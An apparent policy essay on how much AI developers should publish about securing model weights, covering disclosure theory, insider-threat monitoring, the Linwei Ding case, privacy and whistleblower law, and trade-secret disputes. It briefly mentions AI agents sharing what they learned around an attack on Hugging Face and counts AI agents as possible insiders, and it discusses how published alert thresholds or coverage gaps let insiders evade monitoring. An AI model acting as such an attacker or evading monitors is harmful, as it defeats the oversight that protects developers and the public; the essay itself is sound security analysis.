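Most of the model concerns how close an attack is to a first attempt. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but it won't work on people who have heard about it. Swire's 2001 draft breaks this down into how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn. Defenders can partly restore the surprise by moving the pits. Openness may also improve the defence over time, as outsiders find faults and the owner comes under pressure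 to fix them.

Swire (2004) wrote in *Security & Obscurity* that the number of attacks on computer systems and the ease of communication among attackers tilt the balance heavily towards openness. This holds for most systems, but a weight store may be an exception if it is on an isolated network that only a few dozen employees can enter.

Secrecy is more useful for an isolated store because outsiders can't attack it very often. Systems connected to the internet face constant attempts, and Swire cites more than 10,000 attacks a month on US military computers around 2001. An attack on the isolated store might require recruiting an employee or tampering with a device, and a failed attempt could alert the company.

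The store will still contain some standard hardware and software, and attackers can study their own copies. In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Dave Aitel, then at the security company Immunity, criticised Swire for overlooking this. He explained that "attacking" a program usually means analysing a copy that the researcher fully controls and can reset at will. A company should therefore expect capable attackers to find flaws in the standard parts of its system, and secrecy is more useful for protecting how it has combined them.

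Attackers learn more about some defences than others by attacking them. They know at once when a password fails, but they may never know that a hidden camera recorded them or that they set off a silent alert. Swire therefore thought that openness suited firewalls and packaged software better than surveillance, including intrusion-detection systems.

Acting on surveillance can reveal that it exists. During the First World War, British intelligence decrypted a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know, but they made the leak seem to come from inside the Mexican government so that the Germans wouldn't realise Britain could read their messages. A company that explains in detail how it caught a thief can likewise reveal how it watches for others.

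Defenders may misjudge how much attackers have learned. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack warned that underestimating this knowledge leads to bad decisions, such as counting on weeks of safety that the defender doesn't have. Swire agreed that attackers' knowledge was often hard to estimate, but replied that surveillance seemed to be the one clear area where secrecy was essential.

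Defenders don't always learn from an attack. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people notice when a chair is stolen but may not know whether someone hacked them today. A developer may likewise not notice that its weights were copied, so an attacker could learn a great deal from an attempt without the company learning anything.

Communication among attackers probably matters less for model weights than for ordinary software. Hobbyist hackers often publish what they find, while an intelligence agency or a rival company has good reason to keep it secret. But an agency can pass what it learns from one team to the next for years. Swire advised anyone facing a determined and capable enemy to assume the enemy would know about any known flaw in the defence.

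Secrecy works better against less skilled attackers. Security experts told Swire in interviews that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, and he noted that beginners following someone else's instructions could get stuck when a step failed. That was 25 years ago, and AI coding tools may have made it much easier to get past a failed step. AI agents can also share what they learn with one another, as OpenAI's did around the attack on Hugging Face, so a company shouldn't assume that an AI attacker will work alone.

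A company can make old information less useful by changing its defences. Swire recommended doing so at random where possible, but noted that every change has a cost and that the new arrangement must be at least as secure as the old one.

The remaining factor is how much publication would help defenders. According to Swire, publication helps most when many separate users need information that can't be sent only to the friendly ones, and least when an organisation knows who its defenders are and can order them to act. A single weight store is closer to the second case, since the company can instruct its own security team privately. Publication could still help, because outsiders may spot a weakness the team has missed and other developers have similar stores to protect.

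The exact settings of a weight store fit Swire's military case. Its general design is closer to his public-domain case, because RAND has already published so much about how to build one. A newly discovered flaw in equipment that several developers use would fall under his information-sharing case.

The model rates factors as high or low without putting numbers on them, so it can't settle close cases where publication would help both attackers and defenders. Aitel also complained that Swire hadn't defined what made secrecy "effective" and hadn't made testable claims. The model works best as a list of things to consider before publishing a particular detail.

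### A break-even example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an attempted theft in time to stop it. Publishing a description of its defences would lower that chance by 5 percentage points, to 75 per cent. But there is also a chance, *p*, that an outside reader will find a flaw whose repair would raise detection by 20 points. After publication, the expected chance of detection in per cent would be:

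75 + 20*p*

Publication breaks even when expected detection equals the original 80 per cent. This happens when *p*, the chance that outsiders find the flaw, is 5/20, or 25 per cent. Expected detection rises to 83 per cent if that chance is 40 per cent and falls to 77 per cent if it is 10 per cent. In general, the break-even chance is the number of percentage points lost through publication divided by the number gained from the repair.

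The result depends heavily on the size of the loss, which would be hard to estimate in practice. If publication causes a loss of 10 points, the break-even chance of outsiders finding the flaw doubles to 50 per cent. If the loss is 20 points, the company breaks even only if outsiders are certain to find it.

The loss also begins on the day of publication, while the gain begins only after the repair. Suppose an attempt is equally likely at any time over two years. If the repair takes six months, the 20-point gain applies for three-quarters of that period and averages 15 points overall, which raises the break-even chance to 33 per cent. If the repair takes a year, the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent.

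The company could also show the description to a few outside experts in confidence. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and the risk of a leak lowers expected detection by 1 percentage point. Expected detection would be 80 − 1 + (0.3 × 20), or 85 per cent. Publication would match this only if public readers had at least a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. So even if publication would do more harm than good, that alone doesn't justify keeping the description secret from all outsiders.

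Publication may also change how many people attempt a theft. Suppose the chance of an attempt in a given year is 10 per cent, and publication lowers the chance of detecting it from 80 to 75 per cent. The chance of an undetected theft then rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If publication also deters some attackers and so lowers the chance of an attempt to 8 per cent, the chance of an undetected theft returns to 2 per cent.

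Some kinds of openness may deter attackers. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper in which Schechter and Smith argued that attackers who had spent time finding a flaw in common software would avoid companies known to share data about attacks, because sharing would make the flaw less useful against other targets. This could apply to a spy agency that wants to save a valuable flaw for later. It would matter less to a thief who wants one particular model and is willing to use up the flaw to get it.

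### What the evidence covers

The most relevant measurements concern software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. It also increased the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported.

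This is a good reason not to publish the details of a flaw before repairing it, but it applies less to descriptions of working defences. An attacker who learns about a flaw in a common program can try it against everyone who hasn't yet repaired it, but still has to find a way in after learning that a company reviews access to its weights every month.

Enigma is a closer parallel in one respect, because it involved knowledge of how a defence worked. According to Swire, the Allies could make progress against the cipher only after spies had learned enough about the system. The example shows that knowing a defence's design can help attackers, but also that a capable enemy may learn the design without any publication.

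Direct evidence would be a breach that investigators had traced to a company's published description of its own security. Neither the study of software flaws nor the history of Enigma provides such a case. Cases would be hard to identify because investigators rarely know what an intruder read beforehand and, as RAND's experts noted, many major state operations stay secret. Publishing security practices could plausibly lead to a theft, but this evidence doesn't establish that it has.

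### Four grades of detail

A company can publish some details of its security and withhold others, though both sides sometimes argue as if it must publish everything or nothing. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, called this an oversimplification, since advocates of disclosure don't want to reveal every detail. It helps to distinguish between disclosing a control's existence, coverage, performance and configuration. This table gives invented statements about a single control.

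| Grade of detail | What a company might publish | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We monitor data leaving the network that holds our weights." | Very little, since most attackers would assume it |
| Coverage | "The monitoring covers our own data centres but not our cloud providers'." | A gap to aim for |
| Performance | "In last year's test, it detected nine out of ten attempts to copy weights." | A better idea of whether an attempt is worthwhile |
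| Configuration | "It alerts us when a user moves more than 300 megabytes in a day." | A way to avoid detection |

Companies usually have only a weak security reason to hide that a control exists, unless it works only because nobody suspects it, as an unusual kind of decoy might. A company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without publishing the programme's alert thresholds, so the danger of publishing a threshold doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues found public evidence of such a programme at only one company.

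Disclosing what a security programme covers is riskier when it reveals a specific gap. A list of unmonitored buildings would help a burglar and be of little use to most other readers. Disclosing which kinds of attacker a company has prepared for is less risky. When Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the relevant systems from its ASL-3 standard, the public learned of an important limit to its protections, but a foreign intelligence service would already have known that people with access were worth recruiting.

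The public would learn much more from performance figures, provided the company explained the test. If a company detected nine of ten simulated thefts, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent, because ten attempts is a small sample. The result also depends on whether the testers were as skilled as a real thief. An overall rate helps attackers less than a breakdown by method, because the breakdown would show them which methods had worked.

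Poor test results are the hardest to publish because they may both encourage attackers and embarrass the company. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent questions. Once the company has fixed the problem and retested, the security concern is much weaker, and any embarrassment that remains is not a security reason to withhold the result.

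The case for secrecy is strongest for configuration details. Few members of the public could judge whether a 300-megabyte threshold was sensible, but a thief could use the number immediately. Fixed limits and standard encryption methods are exceptions, because they still work when attackers know about them. Insider detection is the hardest case, because the people being monitored may learn some of the settings through their work.

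## Why are insider-threat programmes especially hard to describe in public?

Some of the people an insider-threat programme is meant to catch work for the company. They know much of the defence from their jobs, and they can read whatever the company publishes about the rest, so a careless description can help them steal. It can also hurt innocent employees, because the programme monitors many people who have done nothing wrong.

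### What insiders already know

An engineer who works with model weights knows which systems hold them, who approves requests for access and what normal daily activity looks like. Employees have also been through the company's background checks and security training, so they learn almost nothing new from a published description of either.

More specific statements can help an insider more than an outsider. Suppose a company publishes that it monitors all but one of its research clusters. A foreign hacker may not know which cluster is the exception, but an employee can probably guess. Employees can also test the monitoring in ways that look innocent. If an employee sends a large file to the wrong address and the security team doesn't respond, the employee learns that such transfers may go unnoticed. If the team does call, the employee can apologise for the mistake.

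Secrecy protects only a small part of an insider-threat programme, mainly the alert settings, the decoy files and the choice of whom to investigate. The security team works with these every day, so the company also needs controls that apply to that team, such as RAND's rule that two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

Insiders are also hard to tell apart from their colleagues. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the software company SailPoint, says that someone using legitimate credentials may be malicious, have made a mistake or have lost control of the account. He also counts AI agents working inside a company as possible insiders.

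Thieves are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a company's 2,000 employees is stealing, and that in a year the monitoring flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 20 honest employees and probably the thief. On average, only about one flagged employee in 23 would be guilty.

An employee under investigation may lose access to their work and their colleagues' trust, and may not get either back even if cleared. This limits what a company can publish about individual cases. If only 50 people work directly with the weights, as RAND suggests, a report that one of them came under investigation in March could identify that person to the other 49. Publishing totals covering several years would be safer.

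### Published standards and private detection rules

Government agencies face the same difficulty, but the US government has published the outline of its programmes for more than a decade. President Obama's Executive Order 13587, reproduced in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), required every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. It also created a task force to write common rules. Obama signed the resulting policy and minimum standards on 21 November 2012, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal*.

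The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how agencies can meet the 26 minimum standards. The national policy requires each agency to put a senior official in charge, monitor activity on classified networks, and train staff to recognise and report warning signs. Each agency must also combine information from its security, counterintelligence and human-resources offices, and consult lawyers and privacy officials.

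The policy sets out what an agency must be able to do and lets the agency adapt the programme to its own systems. It doesn't give the number of files an analyst can copy before an alert goes off. Agencies assess their own compliance, the task force assesses it independently, and both report to a steering committee of senior officials. The public can therefore read the standard without learning which agencies have trouble meeting it.

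The duties of private companies that handle classified information are also public. Guidance from DCSA (2026), the Defense Department agency that oversees their security, requires them to have a programme that can gather, combine and report signs of an insider threat. A corporate group that runs one programme across several companies must give the agency its implementation plan. The guidance links to a public sample plan.

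The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian infrastructure, writes for a wider audience. It published a revised *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, six years after the first edition. The new material covers remote work, the use of AI to deceive employees, visitor screening and departures on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The guide also describes behaviour that may signal a risk. In January, CISA published separate advice on building an insider-threat team, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026).

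The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insider cases for more than 20 years, recommends 22 practices in the 2022 edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* and has also published sample detection rules. One rule, from 2011, focuses on emails sent outside the organisation in the 30 days around an employee's departure, because many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it then. A thief who reads this may start earlier. An organisation can respond by choosing a different period and not announcing it.

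These publications make it hard for an AI company to argue that naming the official in charge or the departments that take part would endanger its weights, because agencies that guard state secrets follow public standards on these points. The precedent doesn't extend to detection settings or to a named organisation's weaknesses. It also doesn't prove that publishing the standards has been harmless, since a spy who found them useful would be unlikely to report it.

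### What the Ding case made public

The most detailed public account of an AI company catching an insider comes from the criminal case against Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. He took trade secrets about chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the charges didn't involve model weights.

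The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's security in several paragraphs. Prosecutors had a legal reason to include them, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. A company that wants a thief convicted may therefore have to let prosecutors describe some of its defences in public.

According to the indictment, Google used guards, cameras and badge readers, and limited sensitive information to employees whose work required it. It logged certain data transfers and combined records of building entry and network logins, which both software and human analysts examined. For example, Google would investigate if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. It also automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to certain countries.

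These are mostly statements about which controls exist and what they cover. The badge example comes closer to revealing a detection rule, but many security teams use the same idea, and the indictment omits how far apart the two places must be and how quickly anyone responds.

The indictment revealed more about how well Google detected insider threats. Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, and that he first copied their contents into another application and converted them to a different format, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed only when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023.

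When a Google investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted the material, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that another employee had scanned Ding's badge while he was in China, so that he appeared to be in the office.

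Google thus detected the later upload within six days but took about 19 months to find the start of the earlier ones, although the evidence was in its logs all along. CERT's 30-day rule, if applied to cloud uploads as well as email, might have caught the December upload, which came 24 days before Ding resigned. It would have missed the main series, which ended almost eight months before he resigned. A single case can't show how often Google catches insiders, but it gives outsiders the dates of the theft and its discovery, which a general description of monitoring doesn't.

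The reported size of the theft grew during the case. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised this to more than 1,000 in February 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports a later government count of 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. A company's early public statement about what an insider took could be wrong by a similar margin.

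The description of the crime changed too. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* announced that a jury had convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and upheld the trade-secret counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

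Part of the problem was timing. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding committed the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but they relied on evidence from September and October 2023 to show that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, and he ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000. The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October, and Ding is appealing his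 conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". The jury rejected this defence, but an employee may still break a rule about personal cloud accounts without stealing anything, or steal without being a spy. A company that publishes a total for "insider incidents" should therefore explain whether it counts rule-breaking, theft, espionage or some combination of them.

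### What employers have to tell their staff

Because monitoring collects data about employees, privacy law requires companies to tell them some things about it that the companies might prefer to keep quiet.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to explain why it collects personal data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. The employer must also assess the risks before starting any monitoring that is likely to put employees' rights at high risk. Some countries also give staff a say. In Germany, for example, a works council (an elected body that represents employees) has a right to decide jointly with the employer on technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance.

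The European Court of Human Rights, which isn't an EU court but whose judgments bind all EU members, has also stressed that employers should tell workers about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, and told national judges to consider whether the employer had warned employees in advance about the monitoring and its extent. But in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft and had filmed only for a short time. A company can therefore sometimes investigate a particular suspect secretly, but this doesn't justify permanent secret monitoring of everyone.

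California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has covered employees in full since January 2023. A large employer must tell employees, before or when it collects their data, which categories it collects, why, how long it keeps the data and whether it sells or shares it. The law also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the employer to identify a legal ground from a fixed list before collecting data, and California has no general equivalent of the German works council's right.

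Neither system normally requires an employer to reveal its alert thresholds. The notices generally need statements like "We log file transfers to detect theft and keep the logs for a year" rather than a list of suspicious file sizes. But when software alone makes a decision with serious consequences, such as dismissing an employee, the GDPR entitles the employee to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers such information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

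An AI company with staff in both places therefore has to write a general description of its monitoring anyway. The notice goes to employees, not the public, but a company can't count on thousands of current and former employees to keep it from a determined spy. Publishing the same text should usually add little security risk.

### When monitoring catches a whistleblower

Someone who wants to report a danger may copy documents, write to people outside the company and avoid telling a manager, as may someone who wants to sell secrets. The monitoring system records this activity before anyone knows its purpose, so the company may identify a whistleblower while looking for a thief.

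A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to distinguish a dismissal for leaking from retaliation for raising security concerns. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and that he had earlier warned the board about weak protection against foreign theft. OpenAI has denied that his warning led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the document and the investigation, and publishing either could cause other problems.

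Contracts can discourage staff from reporting concerns, even without monitoring. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back earned shares and that the clause should not have been there. OpenAI then released most former employees from the restriction. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other agreements could deter staff from approaching regulators.

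Two laws now give some protection in such cases, and a bill in Congress would add more.

| Measure | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
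| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (2016) | Individuals who disclose a trade secret | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (as introduced in 2025) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security lapses that could allow theft of AI technology, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with serious dangers | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or managers |

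SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent these reports, and from punishing the people who make them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

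SB 53 defines a protected employee narrowly. The definition may cover an engineer who defends the weights but not someone in sales who sees a troubling email. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more generally, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to journalists.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act stops a company from using trade-secret law against someone who reports a suspected violation in one of the permitted ways. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor under the Act. But the immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to material, so an employee who gets past an access control to collect evidence could still be liable. It also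 doesn't clearly cover reports of a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

What a company publishes can affect this protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who sees the company ignoring one of the framework's security commitments can report a breach of the law. If the framework says little about insiders, employees have fewer such breaches to report.

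The federal bill is the most relevant to weight security because it mentions lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

None of these measures stops the monitoring. An anonymous channel offers little protection if the security team can look up who opened the reporting page. Executive Order 13587 addresses this conflict by barring the federal insider-threat effort from trying to deter or detect disclosures protected by whistleblower law. The rule limits the purpose of the monitoring, but an analyst could still come across a lawful report by accident. A company that copied the rule would also need to decide what the analyst must do next.

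### What a company can say about its programme

A company can say whether its programme covers contractors, executives and staff at its cloud providers, and whether it includes personal devices. The argument over who counted as an insider under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard might have been much shorter if the company had published a clear definition.

A company can name the senior official in charge of the insider-threat programme and say who has to approve a search of an employee's messages. It can also explain who would investigate that official or the chief executive, and whether anyone outside the security team checks searches afterwards. Knowing that a lawyer must approve a search is of little use to a thief, but an employee deciding whether to report a problem may care a great deal about who that lawyer works for.

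Safeguards for staff are the easiest part to publish, because they restrict the company more than they reveal about how it detects threats. The company can promise that a person will review every alert before anyone loses their job, and that the accused can normally see the allegation and respond. It can also publish its whistleblowing policy in full. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven AI companies had done this: OpenAI, which published its policy after the dispute over its exit agreements.

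The company can also say that investigators have no access to its anonymous channel's records and must pass any protected report they find to someone independent. Employees would need some way to know that investigators follow these rules. An outside reviewer could compare a sample of searches with the approvals on file and publish how many searches lacked approval, without naming anyone or revealing what prompted the searches.

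## Which commercial interests justify silence?

A company can have a good business reason to keep a fact secret even if it wouldn't help a thief. The strongest reasons concern things a rival could copy, such as the weights, an original security design or a research method. A company may also owe confidentiality to its suppliers and customers. Fear of embarrassment or lawsuits is a weaker reason, because silence then mostly protects the company from the consequences of poor security or inaccurate claims.

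### What counts as a trade secret

The US definition of a trade secret, in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

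Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known parts can qualify if people in the field don't know exactly how the parts fit together.

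| Item | Is it a trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the company hasn't released | Almost certainly | They cost a fortune to produce and a rival could use them at once, but a careless company might fail the "reasonable measures" condition |
| A custom security design | Partly | RAND and others have published the standard parts, but a rival could save work by copying an original combination |
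| The existence of an insider-threat programme | Almost certainly not | Such programmes are common, and a rival gains nothing by learning of one more |
| An embarrassing audit result | Probably not the overall result, but perhaps the detailed findings | A rival can't build anything with a poor grade, but could learn from an account of which designs failed |

The audit result is the hardest of the four, and the answer may differ between the US and the EU. The directive's introduction suggests that information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. A company could argue that a bad audit result fits this description. But the directive leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest, and protects people who reveal wrongdoing for the sake of the general public.

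Owning a trade secret doesn't stop a company from publishing it, so a company that says it can't usually means that it doesn't want to. The law gives the owner rights against people who take or leak the information, and the owner can give up those rights at any time.

### Secrets handed to a government

Trade secret protection has no fixed expiry date, but it ends if the owner publishes the information. Rivals can then use the information freely, and the owner can't make it secret again. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end the protection, so a company can show an original security design to an auditor and still keep it as a trade secret.

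The main US case on trade secrets given to a government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides before it could sell them. It objected when Congress let the agency publish some of this data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court ruled that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law said when it submitted the data:

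- **Before October 1972**, the law didn't promise confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law barred the agency from disclosing them. Monsanto could seek compensation if the agency did so anyway.
- **After 1978**, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell its products, so it had no claim.

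In a footnote to the ruling, the court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If a pesticide's sales fall because published data show harmful side effects, the company hasn't had a trade secret taken. By the same reasoning, a developer that loses customers after reporting a failed security test hasn't lost a trade secret. It would have a stronger trade-secret claim if the report let a rival copy its defences.

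A government can't always avoid paying compensation just by announcing its terms in advance. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. Unlike a warning about side effects, the ingredient lists were valuable to competitors.

### xAI's challenge to California

A current case tests whether trade-secret and free-speech arguments can defeat an AI disclosure law, California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether the data include personal information.

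Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 over the state's training data law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

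On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too general. xAI hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or much larger than its rivals', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. A developer that calls a security practice a trade secret should expect the same demand for specifics.

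Other companies have complied. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries. xAI itself published a short summary the day after it sued, and said the summary revealed no trade secrets.

*Monsanto* might still help xAI on one point. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it covers models released since 2022, so xAI could argue that it assembled some of its data before it had any warning that it would have to describe them.

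xAI's free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under "strict scrutiny", which xAI wants, few disclosure laws would survive. Bernal applied "intermediate scrutiny", because AB 2013 gives consumers information about a product. Under this test, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but suspending the law required a likelihood.

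xAI appealed. It argued that "consumer curiosity" wasn't a good enough reason to force companies to speak, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

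Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The trade-secret argument is less of a threat to SB 53 which, unlike AB 2013, lets developers redact their trade secrets.

A ruling by the same appeals court on 9 November suggests which security disclosures would be easiest to defend. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges blocked the state's rules on reporting supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks because they thought those rules probably violated the First Amendment.

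A rule requiring developers to report how many people can copy their weights would resemble the part that survived, because companies would be disclosing a fact about their own operations. A rule requiring a general account of risks and plans would look more like the part the court blocked. The analogy isn't exact, since a state could argue that preventing mass casualties is a much stronger reason for disclosure than informing investors or shoppers.

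### How a security report can give away research

Some research methods worth keeping secret can be explained in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with enough chips and engineers can apply a stolen method to every model it later trains, while stolen weights give it only one model to start from.

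They also warn that conference talks, draft papers and marketing material can reveal such methods. At the fourth of their five security levels, they recommend reviewing what staff publish.

A description of security could reveal research in the same way. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments so that few employees know all of it. If a company announced that it had isolated a team working on long-term memory, rivals would learn that it considered this research important enough to isolate.

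Even a reassuring security figure can reveal how many parameters, or learned numbers, a model has, which many developers keep secret. Suppose a company says that it lets only one gigabyte of data a day leave its secure network, so a thief would need five and a half years to copy its best model. Multiplying the two figures shows that the model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. It therefore has about 2 trillion parameters if each is stored in one byte, or about 1 trillion if each takes two. The company could say "more than a year" instead, which would still show that the limit is strict but reveal much less about the model.

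Trade-secret law may not help much once a method gets out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise the methods they know belong to the company. In June 2026, a judge dismissed for the second time a claim by xAI that OpenAI had encouraged new hires to steal xAI's secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she ruled that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Developers therefore have good reason to be careful about what they reveal.

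This argument covers only details that reveal something about the research, not how often a company repeats background checks or who can approve a search of an employee's messages. It also weakens over time, because a method loses its commercial value once rivals discover it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A company could delay publishing a sensitive description until the method is common knowledge.

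### Confidentiality owed to suppliers and customers

Developers also hold information that belongs to other companies. A cloud provider may tell a developer how it guards its data centres on condition that the developer keeps this secret. A security vendor may restrict what its customers say about its product, and some software licences ban publishing test results without the maker's consent. A bank that runs a model on its own computers may want the location of its copy kept secret.

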